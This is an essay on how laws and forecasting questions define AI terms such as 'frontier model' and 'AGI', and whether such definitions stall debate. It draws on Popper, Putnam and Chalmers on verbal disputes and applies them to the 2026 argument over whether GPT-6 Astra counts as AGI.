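# Fixed Definitions of AI Terms in Law and Forecasting, and Whether They Stall Debate

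## What is being fixed when a law or a forecast defines an AI term?

Laws, contracts and forecasting questions about artificial intelligence (AI) have to state in advance what their terms cover, because somebody will later have to decide whether a particular system falls under them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), counts a large general-purpose model as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Two companies could train models that do equally well on every test, one with slightly more operations than the threshold and the other with slightly fewer. Only the company above the threshold would have to publish a transparency report when it releases its model, and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services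 within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, such as a death resulting from the theft of the model's trained parameters.

Legislators chose 10^26 operations as a legal threshold, but nobody discovered that AI becomes dangerous at that point. One complaint about such definitions is that they stall debate about the things they name. Whether the complaint is fair depends on the kind of definition and on what "stall" means.

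### The terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. The definition in Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act also includes assigning a value to such a number. Training a model takes an enormous number of these steps, and developers and regulators count the total. A machine doing a billion billion per second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal definition or duty applies.

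In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Committee staff at the California State Assembly, analysing SB 53, described frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. The act itself is more specific. The model must have learned from broad data, produce general output, adapt to many tasks, and have taken more than the stated amount of computation to train. A model can therefore meet either the ordinary or the legal definition without meeting the other. One that crosses the computation threshold still counts as a frontier model under the act long after better models have overtaken it. And a developer who found a way to train with much less computation could build one of the most capable models without crossing the threshold.

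Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *AGI*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports roughly this meaning as the common usage, but also lists many competing definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term for systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Other definitions are based on economic effects rather than abilities, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

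Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field, though some bills use the word more loosely. People often confuse it with AGI. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a system's generality is separate from its ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

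### Four kinds of definition

A dictionary definition reports how people already use a word. It can be right or wrong, depending on how accurately it captures that usage, according to Philosophy Pages, an online guide to logic. METR's sentence about what AGI commonly means is a dictionary definition, and it may not stay accurate for long. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. If he is right, that definition needs rewriting, even if nothing about the machines has changed.

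An essentialist definition is presented as a discovery of what a thing really is. The usual illustration is John Locke's distinction, which opens the survey of kinds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008). The word "gold" stands for a set of noticeable qualities, such as being yellow, heavy and malleable. Those qualities depend on the constitution of the metal's minute parts. To learn that constitution, a chemist has to study gold rather than the word.

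Some arguments about AGI look like this. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with language models, because predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can go on to do almost anything else. Joscha Bach, one of the pioneers of the AGI idea, denies that current machines qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less reading. Each seems to think he is right about what general intelligence is, rather than to be describing usage or proposing a convention. Gold turned out to have an underlying structure that explained its colour and weight, but whether general intelligence has one is an open question. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that searching for essences was a poor way to conduct inquiry in any case.

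A stipulative definition is a decision to use a word in a certain sense for a certain purpose. METR reports the common usage of AGI, then says that for the rest of its paper the term will mean AI that can take over most non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including projects that take months. Readers may find this definition inconvenient or eccentric, but they can't call it false, because METR never claimed that anyone else uses the term that way.

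An operational definition names the test or measurement used to decide whether a term applies, and the result can depend heavily on the details of the procedure. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark organisers' standard software, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. If general intelligence were defined as a score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would meet the definition with the adapter but not with the standard software, so the definition would also have to specify the software.

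These kinds overlap, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of its own longer list. The labels "dictionary", "essentialist" and "stipulative" describe what the definer claims to be doing, whereas "operational" describes what the definition contains. California's definition of a frontier model is therefore both stipulative and operational. METR's definition is stipulative but hardly operational, since it includes no test for what counts as expert level. Hitchcock's *Definition* (2021) adds that a definer may also be advocating, which means pressing other people to adopt a meaning. Much public talk about AGI is probably advocacy in this sense.

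Legislators' definitions mostly fall between reporting how a word is used and stipulating what it will mean. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. The definer respects the word's central uses, decides the rest, and asks for the result to be judged by whether it serves its purpose. SB 53 explicitly ties its definition of "frontier model" to ordinary usage. California's Department of Technology must assess every year whether to recommend updating the definition so that it applies to models that really are at the frontier.

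People can easily mistake one kind of definition for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then rational by definition, and we learn nothing about the world from saying so. In the same way, every frontier model in California's sense took more than 10^26 operations to train. It doesn't follow that any of these models is dangerous, or that a model that took fewer operations is safe.

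### What the wording decides

A definition in a statute determines who owes which duties to whom. Garcia and Tursman, in a handbook on AI definitions for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, assume that no single correct definition of AI exists. They treat each definition as a choice that affects the law's scope, its enforcement, and which institution has authority. They also observe that a law's effect often depends on the terms defined alongside AI. Under SB 53, for example, a company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Two firms with identical models can therefore owe different duties because their revenues differ.

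European legislators use their compute threshold differently, as a proxy for capability. Under the AI Act, a model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Since these can't be measured directly, the authorities presume, under the European Commission's *Article 51*, that a model has them once its training computation passes a stated number of FLOP. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, and must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In California's definition, by contrast, passing the number is part of what makes a model a frontier model. A European developer can therefore reasonably ask whether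 the number tracks capability in a particular case. In California, that question matters for judging whether the law is a good one but doesn't affect whether it applies.

Forecasting questions serve a different purpose from laws, and they define their terms in resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is settled. A question about a named test, with a date and a source for the result, can be answered yes or no, whereas the answer to "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" could still be disputed in 2030. Once a question has an answer, forecasts can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

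In an invented example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 Astra will score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3. If the criteria allow the adapter, the answer is yes and the forecaster's score is 0.04. If they require the standard software, the answer is no and the score is 0.64. The forecaster's belief about the model is the same in both cases. A good forecaster can therefore look bad because the criteria were loose, and even a question with precise criteria may be one that few people cared about.

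### What it would mean to stall debate

The criticism that fixed definitions stall debate contains at least three claims. The first is that people stop arguing before the question is settled. The second is that they keep arguing, but about what the word means instead of the underlying question. The third is that a definition stays in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. An outdated threshold might bind companies for years while people actively argue about it, which would make the third claim true and the first false.

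Some arguments ought to stop; for example, an official should be able to read an incident report without first debating what intelligence is. To show that a definition ended an argument too soon, one would need to show that the question was still open and that people gave it up once the definition was adopted. Signs of this would include fewer studies, no rival measures, and legislators citing the number in the definition as though it settled the question. Continued research and open challenge would count against the claim, as would evidence that debate stopped because the question had been answered well. Interest can also fade for reasons unrelated to the definition, so a comparison with a similar question that had no fixed definition is better evidence than a comparison of the same question before and after.

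The legislature that passed SB 53, at least, did not consider the matter closed. It wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the act, describes it as a way to generate evidence for later policy. These are intentions, so testing the claim that fixed definitions stall debate requires seeing whether anyone acts on them.

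The claim that fixed definitions shift argument from the substance to the word needs qualifying, because the shift also happens without them. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted, so anyone who wanted to disagree first had to guess what they meant.

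The best evidence that a fixed definition stalls debate would be people who agree about what a system can do but still argue over its label, and who do so more after the definition is adopted than before. Arguments over a label aren't enough by themselves. Cases in which agreed wording sent people back to measurements would be evidence against stalling. Philosophers call a disagreement a verbal dispute when it appears to be about facts but arises from a disagreement about what a word means. Many legal arguments resemble verbal disputes but are substantive. Two lobbyists may accept every technical fact about a model and still fight over whether it should count as a frontier model, because they disagree about whether its maker should have to report incidents.

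Whether a definition has outlived its reasons is easier to check, because legislators often write the reasons down. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's act, gives reasons for the computation threshold. According to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the threshold is an "initial" one that should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and thresholds should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk. If computation stopped predicting those things and the threshold still bound developers, the definition would have outlived its reasons. It would not have done so if legislators revised it promptly, or if it was old but its reasons still held.

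SB 53 provides for review, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Garcia and Tursman found that drafters often copy whole definitions with little awareness of the assumptions behind them, so a state could adopt another state's wording after the reasons for it no longer hold. They also recall that American legislators wrote early telecommunications law around voice calls over dedicated circuits, and that regulators later found it hard to classify networks that send data in packets.

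## Does the search for a true definition hold inquiry back?

Popper made an older and much broader complaint about definitions in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He claimed in chapter 11 that every discipline using Aristotle's method of definition had "remained arrested in a state of empty verbiage and barren scholasticism", and that the sciences had progressed only as far as they had got rid of it. If he was right, anyone who tries to discover what AGI really is has chosen a method with a very bad record. Legislators and forecasters write definitions too, but it isn't obvious that they are using Aristotle's method.

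### Popper's argument

Popper begins with what Aristotle expected of a definition, using an example that appears in *Open Society condensed Chapter 11 Essentialism* (2006), an abridgement mostly in Popper's own words. "A puppy is a young dog" names a thing and then describes its essence, meaning the properties that make it the thing it is. "A puppy has four legs" is true but doesn't define a puppy, because horses have four legs too. "A puppy is brown" also fails as a definition, because some puppies aren't brown and colour has nothing to do with being a puppy. Aristotle thought definitions of essences were the basic premises of science, and the rest of knowledge followed from them by deduction. Finished knowledge would be a sort of encyclopaedia with an entry for every essence.

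Aristotle thought that people reach definitions only after many observations, but that observation can't show that a definition is correct. For that he relied on intellectual intuition, a faculty for grasping essences without error. Popper accepted that people have something like this intuition, as when a child gets the feel of multiplication. But he denied that such an experience can establish that an idea is true, however self-evident it feels. Two people with opposite intuitions about the essence of intelligence would have no way to find out which of them was wrong.

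Popper argued that we can't do without intuition by defining every term carefully, because each definition contains further terms that need definitions of their own. If every definition brings in two such terms, the tenth round has 1,024 of them. Since a language has a limited number of words, the definitions eventually become circular. In the lecture notes *Definition*, the philosopher Antoni Diller takes the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" and replaces "cat" with a dictionary's definition, then replaces a noun in that definition, and so on, until "cat" reappears after a few rounds.

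Diller uses this regress against Richard Crossman, later a British cabinet minister, who suggested in 1937 that if the law compelled politicians to define their terms, their speeches would be shorter and many of their disagreements would turn out to be purely verbal. The regress defeats a demand to define everything, but it is a much weaker objection to a request to define one troublesome word. A company that asks what "frontier model" means in California law can stop once it reaches a number of operations, because it knows how to count them. Popper accepted this sort of stopping point. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he says that no concept is perfectly precise, but that "thirty pence" is usually precise enough for someone buying a kettle.

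Popper's alternative to Aristotle was to read definitions from right to left. If we read "A puppy is a young dog" from left to right, it answers the question "What is a puppy?" and we seem to learn something about puppies. Popper read it as an answer to "What shall we call a young dog?", which makes "puppy" just a short label. He thought science needed only the labels. For example, engineers use "local Mach number" for the ratio between the speed of the air over part of an aircraft and the local speed of sound. They could write out the full description every time, and their text would be longer but mean the same thing.

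In the passages that Wilkins quotes in *Did Popper and Quine invent "Aristotelian essentialism"?* (2012), Popper uses "methodological essentialism" for the view that science should discover the hidden nature, or essence, of things and describe it in definitions. A methodological nominalist tries to describe how things behave, and especially whether their behaviour has regularities. Both terms describe methods, and Popper wasn't denying that essences exist. He later found the word "nominalism" a little misleading, because he had never accepted the classical doctrine of that name. Diller suggests applying Popper's advice by replacing "What is consciousness?" with a question Popper asked, which is what biological achievements consciousness helps with. The same advice applied to AGI would mean asking whether a particular system can finish a months-long project as well as an expert.

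Popper thought it was a prejudice to believe that loose terms make for loose science. "Sand dune" is vague, but a geologist who needs more precision can say "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high". He argued that even the problem with simultaneity came from a false assumption, not a vague term. The assumption would have been harmless only if signals could travel infinitely fast, and Einstein found it while working on a physical problem. Studying what physicists "really meant" by the word would probably have achieved nothing. Popper therefore rejected the view that Einstein's success came from operational analysis, an approach associated with the physicist Percy Bridgman.

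According to Popper, a discipline gets stuck in two stages. People first turn from the question they were studying to quibbling over words. Later they notice that nobody can win an argument about a definition, and they lose faith in argument altogether, leaving the original question unsettled.

### Were the disciplines really arrested?

This explains how definitions could stall a discipline, but Popper offers little evidence that they did. His chapter moves quickly from medieval philosophy to the German romantics, with an aside that much social science still belongs to the Middle Ages. The claim has been examined more closely in taxonomy, the classification of living things.

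David Hull, a philosopher of biology who had attended Popper's graduate seminar, published a paper in 1965 whose title blamed essentialism for two thousand years of stasis in taxonomy. In the story that he and the biologist Ernst Mayr popularized, naturalists believed that every species had an essence, a set of traits that all its members shared and nothing else did, until Darwin freed biology from this belief. Wilkins looked for these naturalists while writing a doctoral thesis and found little evidence that they had existed. Many people wrote about the essence of life or of an organ, but they did not require every member of a species to share a defining set of traits. Paul Farber had raised doubts in the 1970s, and the historian Polly Winsor made a similar case to Wilkins's in 2003. If they are right, essentialist definitions can't have held taxonomists back for two thousand years, because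 taxonomists weren't using them.

This removes one case but leaves open whether Popper was right about others. His general claim is also hard to test. Newton's *Principia* opens with eight definitions, including one of mass, and physics did not stall. A follower of Popper could reply that these definitions were only labels, and perhaps they were. But if any definition counts as a label whenever its science does well, no historical case could count against the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his rule that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", but he gave none for his own historical claim. He also did not separate the effect of dropping Aristotle's definitions from the effect of taking up experiment and mathematics, though both changes happened in the same sciences at roughly the same time.

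According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, classicists exposed mistakes in another part of the book, Popper's scholarship on Plato, though later writers still had to deal with his arguments. It seems reasonable to keep his account of how arguments over essences go wrong and to treat the phrase "every discipline" as rhetoric.

The history of the word "life" supports the same conclusion. Diller lists a definition attributed to Aristotle, under which living things have souls. After Darwin, John Maynard Smith proposed defining life by multiplication, variation and heredity, the properties needed for evolution by natural selection. After the discovery of DNA, Mayr proposed defining it by the possession of a genetic programme. The definitions changed after the biology did, and nothing in this sequence suggests that they slowed it.

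### Water, acid and the end of inquiry

Diller counts these changes against essentialism, since a correct account of an essence should stay correct. But an essentialist can reply that biologists were getting better at describing the same thing. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this reply much stronger in the 1970s. According to Oderberg's *Real Essentialism* (2007), their work persuaded many philosophers that science discovers essences, for example that water is essentially H2O and heat is essentially the motion of molecules.

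In their account, people first point at samples of the stuff in a lake and call it "water", without knowing what it consists of. From then on the word refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples. Later speakers use it intending to talk about the same stuff, and leave the hard cases to experts. Eventually chemists find that the samples consist of H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical structure would not be water, even if everybody had been calling it that. Water is in this sense a natural kind, a class whose members belong together because of their shared nature, whether or not people find it convenient to group them.

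In *Definitions and the Growth of Knowledge*, Kublikowski (2016) uses Putnam's account to defend definitions of things against Popper. One of the examples is "acid". Antoine Lavoisier thought that oxygen made a substance an acid, but Humphry Davy later showed that muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, contains none. If "acid" had been only Lavoisier's label for substances containing oxygen, Davy would have shown only that muriatic acid was misnamed. Chemists concluded instead that Lavoisier had been wrong about acids. Popper's right-to-left reading has trouble explaining this, because it treats a definition as a way of introducing a label, which can't be wrong about anything.

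So some definitions do report discoveries, but they come at the end of an inquiry, or at least well into it. Nobody found H2O by reflecting on the word "water", and chemists could do a great deal of chemistry before they knew the formula. Kublikowski also grants that such definitions stay partial and open to revision. Putnam is therefore quite close to Popper on method, since neither thought that intuition could justify a claim about a thing's nature.

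Kublikowski's case for the existence of natural kinds is weaker. One argument is that people communicate fairly well using descriptions of kinds, so at least some of the descriptions must be adequate. But people also communicate well about weeds and furniture, and nobody expects all weeds to share a hidden structure. The other argument is that belief in natural kinds has helped science grow. That may be true, but like Popper's opposite claim, it needs a comparison with what scientists would have achieved otherwise.

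Antonov (2022), in *Karl Popper and the Problem of Essentialism in Philosophy*, goes further and argues that essentialism is the main way in which sciences develop. On this reading, Popper's real objection was to "ultimate" explanations, which neither need nor allow further explanation. Antonov quotes him conceding that much is hidden from us and that much of it may be discovered. The article's best example is the atom. When Democritus proposed atoms, nobody could say how to detect one. A rule against talking about hidden natures would have been a bad rule because a strict empiricist would have rejected the word.

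Popper's concessions suggest that he wasn't proposing such a rule. Scientists accepted atoms because theories about them made predictions that experimenters could check, and he had no objection to that. Antonov also argues that every scientific conclusion is "ultimate" until somebody overturns it. This seems to miss what Popper meant by the word, because a theory can be the best available while physicists keep looking for something deeper.

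Oderberg is less conciliatory. *Real Essentialism* defends the Aristotelian thesis that everything has a real essence, rejects the arguments of Popper and other critics, and denies that Kripke and Putnam's talk of possible worlds can explain what an essence is. Oderberg also thinks a metaphysician may tell scientists that something could not have happened as they describe, even without knowing how it did happen. Popper feared this kind of authority. If a philosopher announced on such grounds that no machine could be intelligent, engineers could not rebut the claim with measurements.

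### Reading a threshold in the wrong direction

California legislators defined "frontier model" by starting with a description and choosing a name for it. A drafter could replace the name with the full description in every clause without changing any company's duties. The resolution criteria of a forecasting question work the same way, so Popper's attack on essences doesn't apply to either.

Popper wrote that scientists never base an argument on a definition. Lawyers do so every day, because a company's duties depend on whether it falls under the term. The terms in a statute therefore need to be more precise than a geologist's. This is consistent with Popper's view that one should be as precise as the problem demands, since a company needs to know before it trains a model whether the law will apply.

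He also warned against sharpening concepts in advance for problems that haven't arisen, since those problems may never come or may need quite different tools. Legislators and forecasters can't take this advice, because they have to write today the words that will decide a case in 2030. Their best protection is to make those words easy to change. Popper described something similar in science, where testing has to stop at some statement that researchers agree to accept. He compared this agreement to a jury's verdict, which people reach by following rules and then act on, but which a court can still quash. A forecasting question can't be quite as flexible, because forecasters need to know what they are betting on.

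Popper's main objection applies again when somebody treats a stipulated definition as a finding. A developer would make this mistake by assuring a committee that a model poses no catastrophic risk because it falls below California's threshold. A journalist would make it by reporting that "AGI is here" because a system passed the four named tests that a forecasting question uses to define AGI's arrival. The question's definition was written from right to left, to give a short label to passing those tests, and the journalist would be reading it from left to right, as a statement of what AGI is.

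### Could "intelligence" name a natural kind?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach disagree about whether AGI has arrived, but both seem to be talking about something with a nature of its own. Part of their disagreement may be about the word. One could check this with the philosopher David Chalmers's test, which is to ban the word and see what disagreement is left. But if intelligence is a natural kind, as water is, one of them could be right about it, as Davy was right about acids.

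The idea that intelligence has an essence has some support. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject or mental test tended to do well in others. A single underlying cause would explain that, but so would several causes that usually occur together. In machines, scores might rise together for a simpler reason, such as more computation and data. Better evidence would be a mechanism that researchers could find in one system and use to predict what an untested system can do. Wilkins, replying to a reader, doubts that essentialism works in special sciences such as biology, though it might in physics. If Wilkins is right, psychology doesn't look like a promising place to find an essence.

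Another problem, Kublikowski points out, is that people may fix a word's reference with an unusual specimen, as if somebody had introduced "lemon" by pointing at a deformed one. People learned to use "intelligence" mainly about one another. Humans combine memory, planning, language and quick learning, and nobody knows whether that combination reflects one underlying thing or accidents of evolutionary history. Putnam gives the example of "jade", which turned out to cover two different minerals. If "intelligence" is like "jade", then "Is this machine really intelligent?" has no single answer, and people would do better to ask about each ability separately.

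If intelligence is a natural kind after all, a definition of it could be mistaken, and researchers would have reason to keep looking for a better one. Regulators would benefit too, because measuring the underlying trait might predict a model's abilities better than counting operations does. AGI would still not be a natural kind, at least on the common definition, because somebody has to decide which people a system must match and on how much of their work. "Frontier model" would not be one either, because in its ordinary sense it depends on what other companies have built by a given date.

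Even with a complete theory of intelligence, legislators would still have to stipulate definitions, because they would have to choose when a company must start reporting incidents. Chemists know what gold is, but British legislators still had to choose how much of it an alloy must contain to be hallmarked as gold. The lowest standard is 375 parts per thousand.

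## When is an argument about a word worth having?

In *Pragmatism* (1907), the philosopher William James describes a group arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree, it keeps moving so that the trunk always stays between them. James told the group that the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". The man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he does go round it. But he never gets to its side or its back, so in another sense he doesn't. Everyone agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so distinguishing the two senses left them nothing to argue about.

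Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls an argument like this a broadly verbal dispute, because it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. If the parties were reasonable and agreed on the meaning, they would agree about the rest.

Chalmers thinks the more obvious definition, that each party means something different by the same sentence and both are right, is too narrow. Suppose that both people use "going round" to mean whatever English speakers generally mean by it, and that English speakers only ever use the compass sense. Then the person who says that the man didn't go round the squirrel is wrong. But the mistake is about English, and the argument is as pointless as before.

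Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. Two people who disagreed about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse could argue over the same sentence, and their dispute would be factual. Similarly, "Is this machine AGI?" can lead to either kind of dispute. Two engineers who agree on everything the machine can do may be having a verbal dispute, while one of them may have a factual dispute with an investor who has never used it. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly factual. People can also agree only verbally, when they accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

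### Banning the word

It is often hard to tell whether two people mean the same thing by a word, because most of us can't define the words we use. Chalmers proposes a way around this called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word, then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

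As a rough test, the new sentence was part of the old argument if settling it, either way, would also lead the parties to agree about the original sentence. Chalmers gives the example of two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", they will still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit, and without the word "planet" they have trouble finding anything to disagree about.

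For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones. If one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2 and ask what they still disagree about. If one thinks moral responsibility requires freedom-2 and the other thinks freedom-1 is enough, they have a real disagreement. If they agree about what each kind of freedom is worth, they were only arguing about which kind to call "freedom". And if they suspect that they also mean different things by "morally responsible", they can ban that term too and start again.

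Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, gave similar advice in a 2008 essay. He took the idea from the party game Taboo, in which players describe a word to their teammates without saying it or several related words. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they can't say "sound", one says the tree makes vibrations in the air and the other says nobody has an experience of hearing, and both are right. Like Chalmers, he thinks people have to avoid synonyms too. Someone who replaces "AGI" with "human-level AI", for example, hasn't made any progress.

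Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb. It can't define a verbal dispute, because people must already be able to recognise one to carry out the third step. It can also fail when a language has no other words for the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who banned it could no longer state the moral disagreements they might still have. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English and happens only with the most basic concepts. Consciousness may be one of them. If Blaise Agüera y Arcas is right that some people who ask about AGI are really asking whether the machine is conscious, banning both "AGI" and "conscious" could leave them unable to ask their question, even if it has an answer.

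People who agree about everything else may still say they disagree about which thing is *really* AGI, or really freedom. Chalmers replies that they can only be disagreeing about how people use the word or how they should use it. That matters little unless they are linguists. Even Lavoisier's mistake about acids, which seems to be a counterexample, can be described without the word "acid": he was wrong about what makes certain substances sour and corrosive.

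### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left it to users to decide and ended the briefing with the words quoted in the title. Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived.

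Several experts disagreed, including two quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that high scores on particular tests can't show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence. In Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin also denied that AGI had arrived, judging by whether AI had the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

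The two sides agreed on a good deal. None of these three sceptics disputed Astra's test results. Halperin called current models "astounding", and Johnson allowed that Astra might have remarkable new capabilities. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test Brockman had boasted about, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

They even agreed that the word was vague. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it "very poorly defined". Johnson said no definition was stable enough to judge Astra by, and gave this as her reason for not believing that Astra was AGI. But without a stable definition, "Astra is not AGI" is no better supported than "Astra is AGI", because neither sentence has a clear meaning yet.

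If everyone in this argument had to stop saying "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level", at least four disagreements or open questions would remain.

One disagreement is about reliability. Brockman said that Astra could move through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Fried thought it remained to be seen whether it could do advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. Halperin had recently asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to "babysit" it for three hours. This tells us little about Astra, which is a better model, but a good test would be to give Astra a hundred chores of this kind and count how often a person has to step in. Two people could predict very different counts and then see whose prediction was closer.

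Another is about learning on the job. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer said his own idea of AGI had to do with learning. A language model learns during training but afterward remembers things mostly by writing them down, and he wondered whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman thought the important thing was whether a system could learn from the people it worked with and adapt to what they needed, and he considered how it stored its memories a detail. He found it amazing how much these systems could already do with written notes.

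The word "learning" is causing confusion here, so it should go too. The interviewer wonders whether a model's parameters must keep changing after training, while Brockman cares whether the system does a job better because of what happened last week. Both accept that written notes have made models far more useful. The substantive question is whether notes are enough for Astra to improve as much as a new employee would after six months in the same office. Nobody could have known that in the week of its release. Brockman did mention that some of the written instructions OpenAI had painstakingly built up for its models that year now made Astra perform worse. Notes can evidently go out of date, so a system that depends on them must detect which ones to ignore.

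Physical work is a less clear case. One old proposal for testing a machine's general intelligence is to have it make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the AGI Society points out that nobody has tested Astra on several abilities that researchers have proposed measuring. What Astra could do if it controlled a robot is therefore an open factual question. But Brockman and Huang weren't claiming that it could make coffee, so a critic who says that Astra isn't AGI because it can't do a plumber's job is mostly arguing that the definition of AGI should include plumbing.

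The last is about jobs and growth. In March 2026 Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He didn't mention this definition in September, and Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, says such a company is still "a hypothetical" until someone builds one with an AI model. Halperin has a test that doesn't need the word "AGI". People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow, so expectations of growth should push up interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real (after-inflation) rates. If investors believed forecasts of 10% growth, real rates would be somewhere near 10%. They had risen by three or four points since 2021 but were still far below that level.

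This is a good example of arguing about the thing itself, though interest rates show only what investors expect. Investors could be wrong. They could also be right about growth even if Astra matched people at most office work, because companies might take years to reorganise around it. Share prices are even harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's announcement, Nvidia's fell by 2% while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company, rose by 15%. Halperin thinks that stocks reflect too many other things to be much use as a test.

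Other parts of the argument disappear when the word is removed. Walsh meant matching *all* human cognitive capabilities. Brockman didn't claim that Astra had done this, and he would probably concede that an eight-year-old can beat it at something, so the two may not disagree on that point. The question of whether "the AGI era" began on 3 September also disappears once people have said what Astra could do on that date and what earlier models couldn't.

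Brockman and Huang may also agree partly in words only. Brockman was thinking of a system that adapts to people and can use their software. If Huang meant the same thing in September as in March, he was talking about founding a very valuable company. A model could easily do what Brockman described without founding such a company.

The dispute over Astra was therefore partly verbal, and the factual parts of it were more interesting.

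### Words that people have reason to fight over

Chalmers thinks some arguments about words are worth having, because the meaning of a word sometimes decides what happens to people. Whether a killing counts as "murder" may in some sense be a verbal question, but a court has to answer it. Contracts and promises can raise similar questions. In Monty Python's argument sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two characters may just mean different things by "argument", but they have to settle what the word means to know whether he got what he paid for.

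The same words about the same machine can therefore be worth arguing over at one time and not at another. The term "AGI" used to have consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He could leave the term vague because nothing in the contract depended on it any longer. Chalmers also imagines a prize that is awarded only if the man went round the squirrel. A forecasting question about AGI is a prize of that kind, so forecasters have good reason to argue about wording that would otherwise not be worth arguing about.

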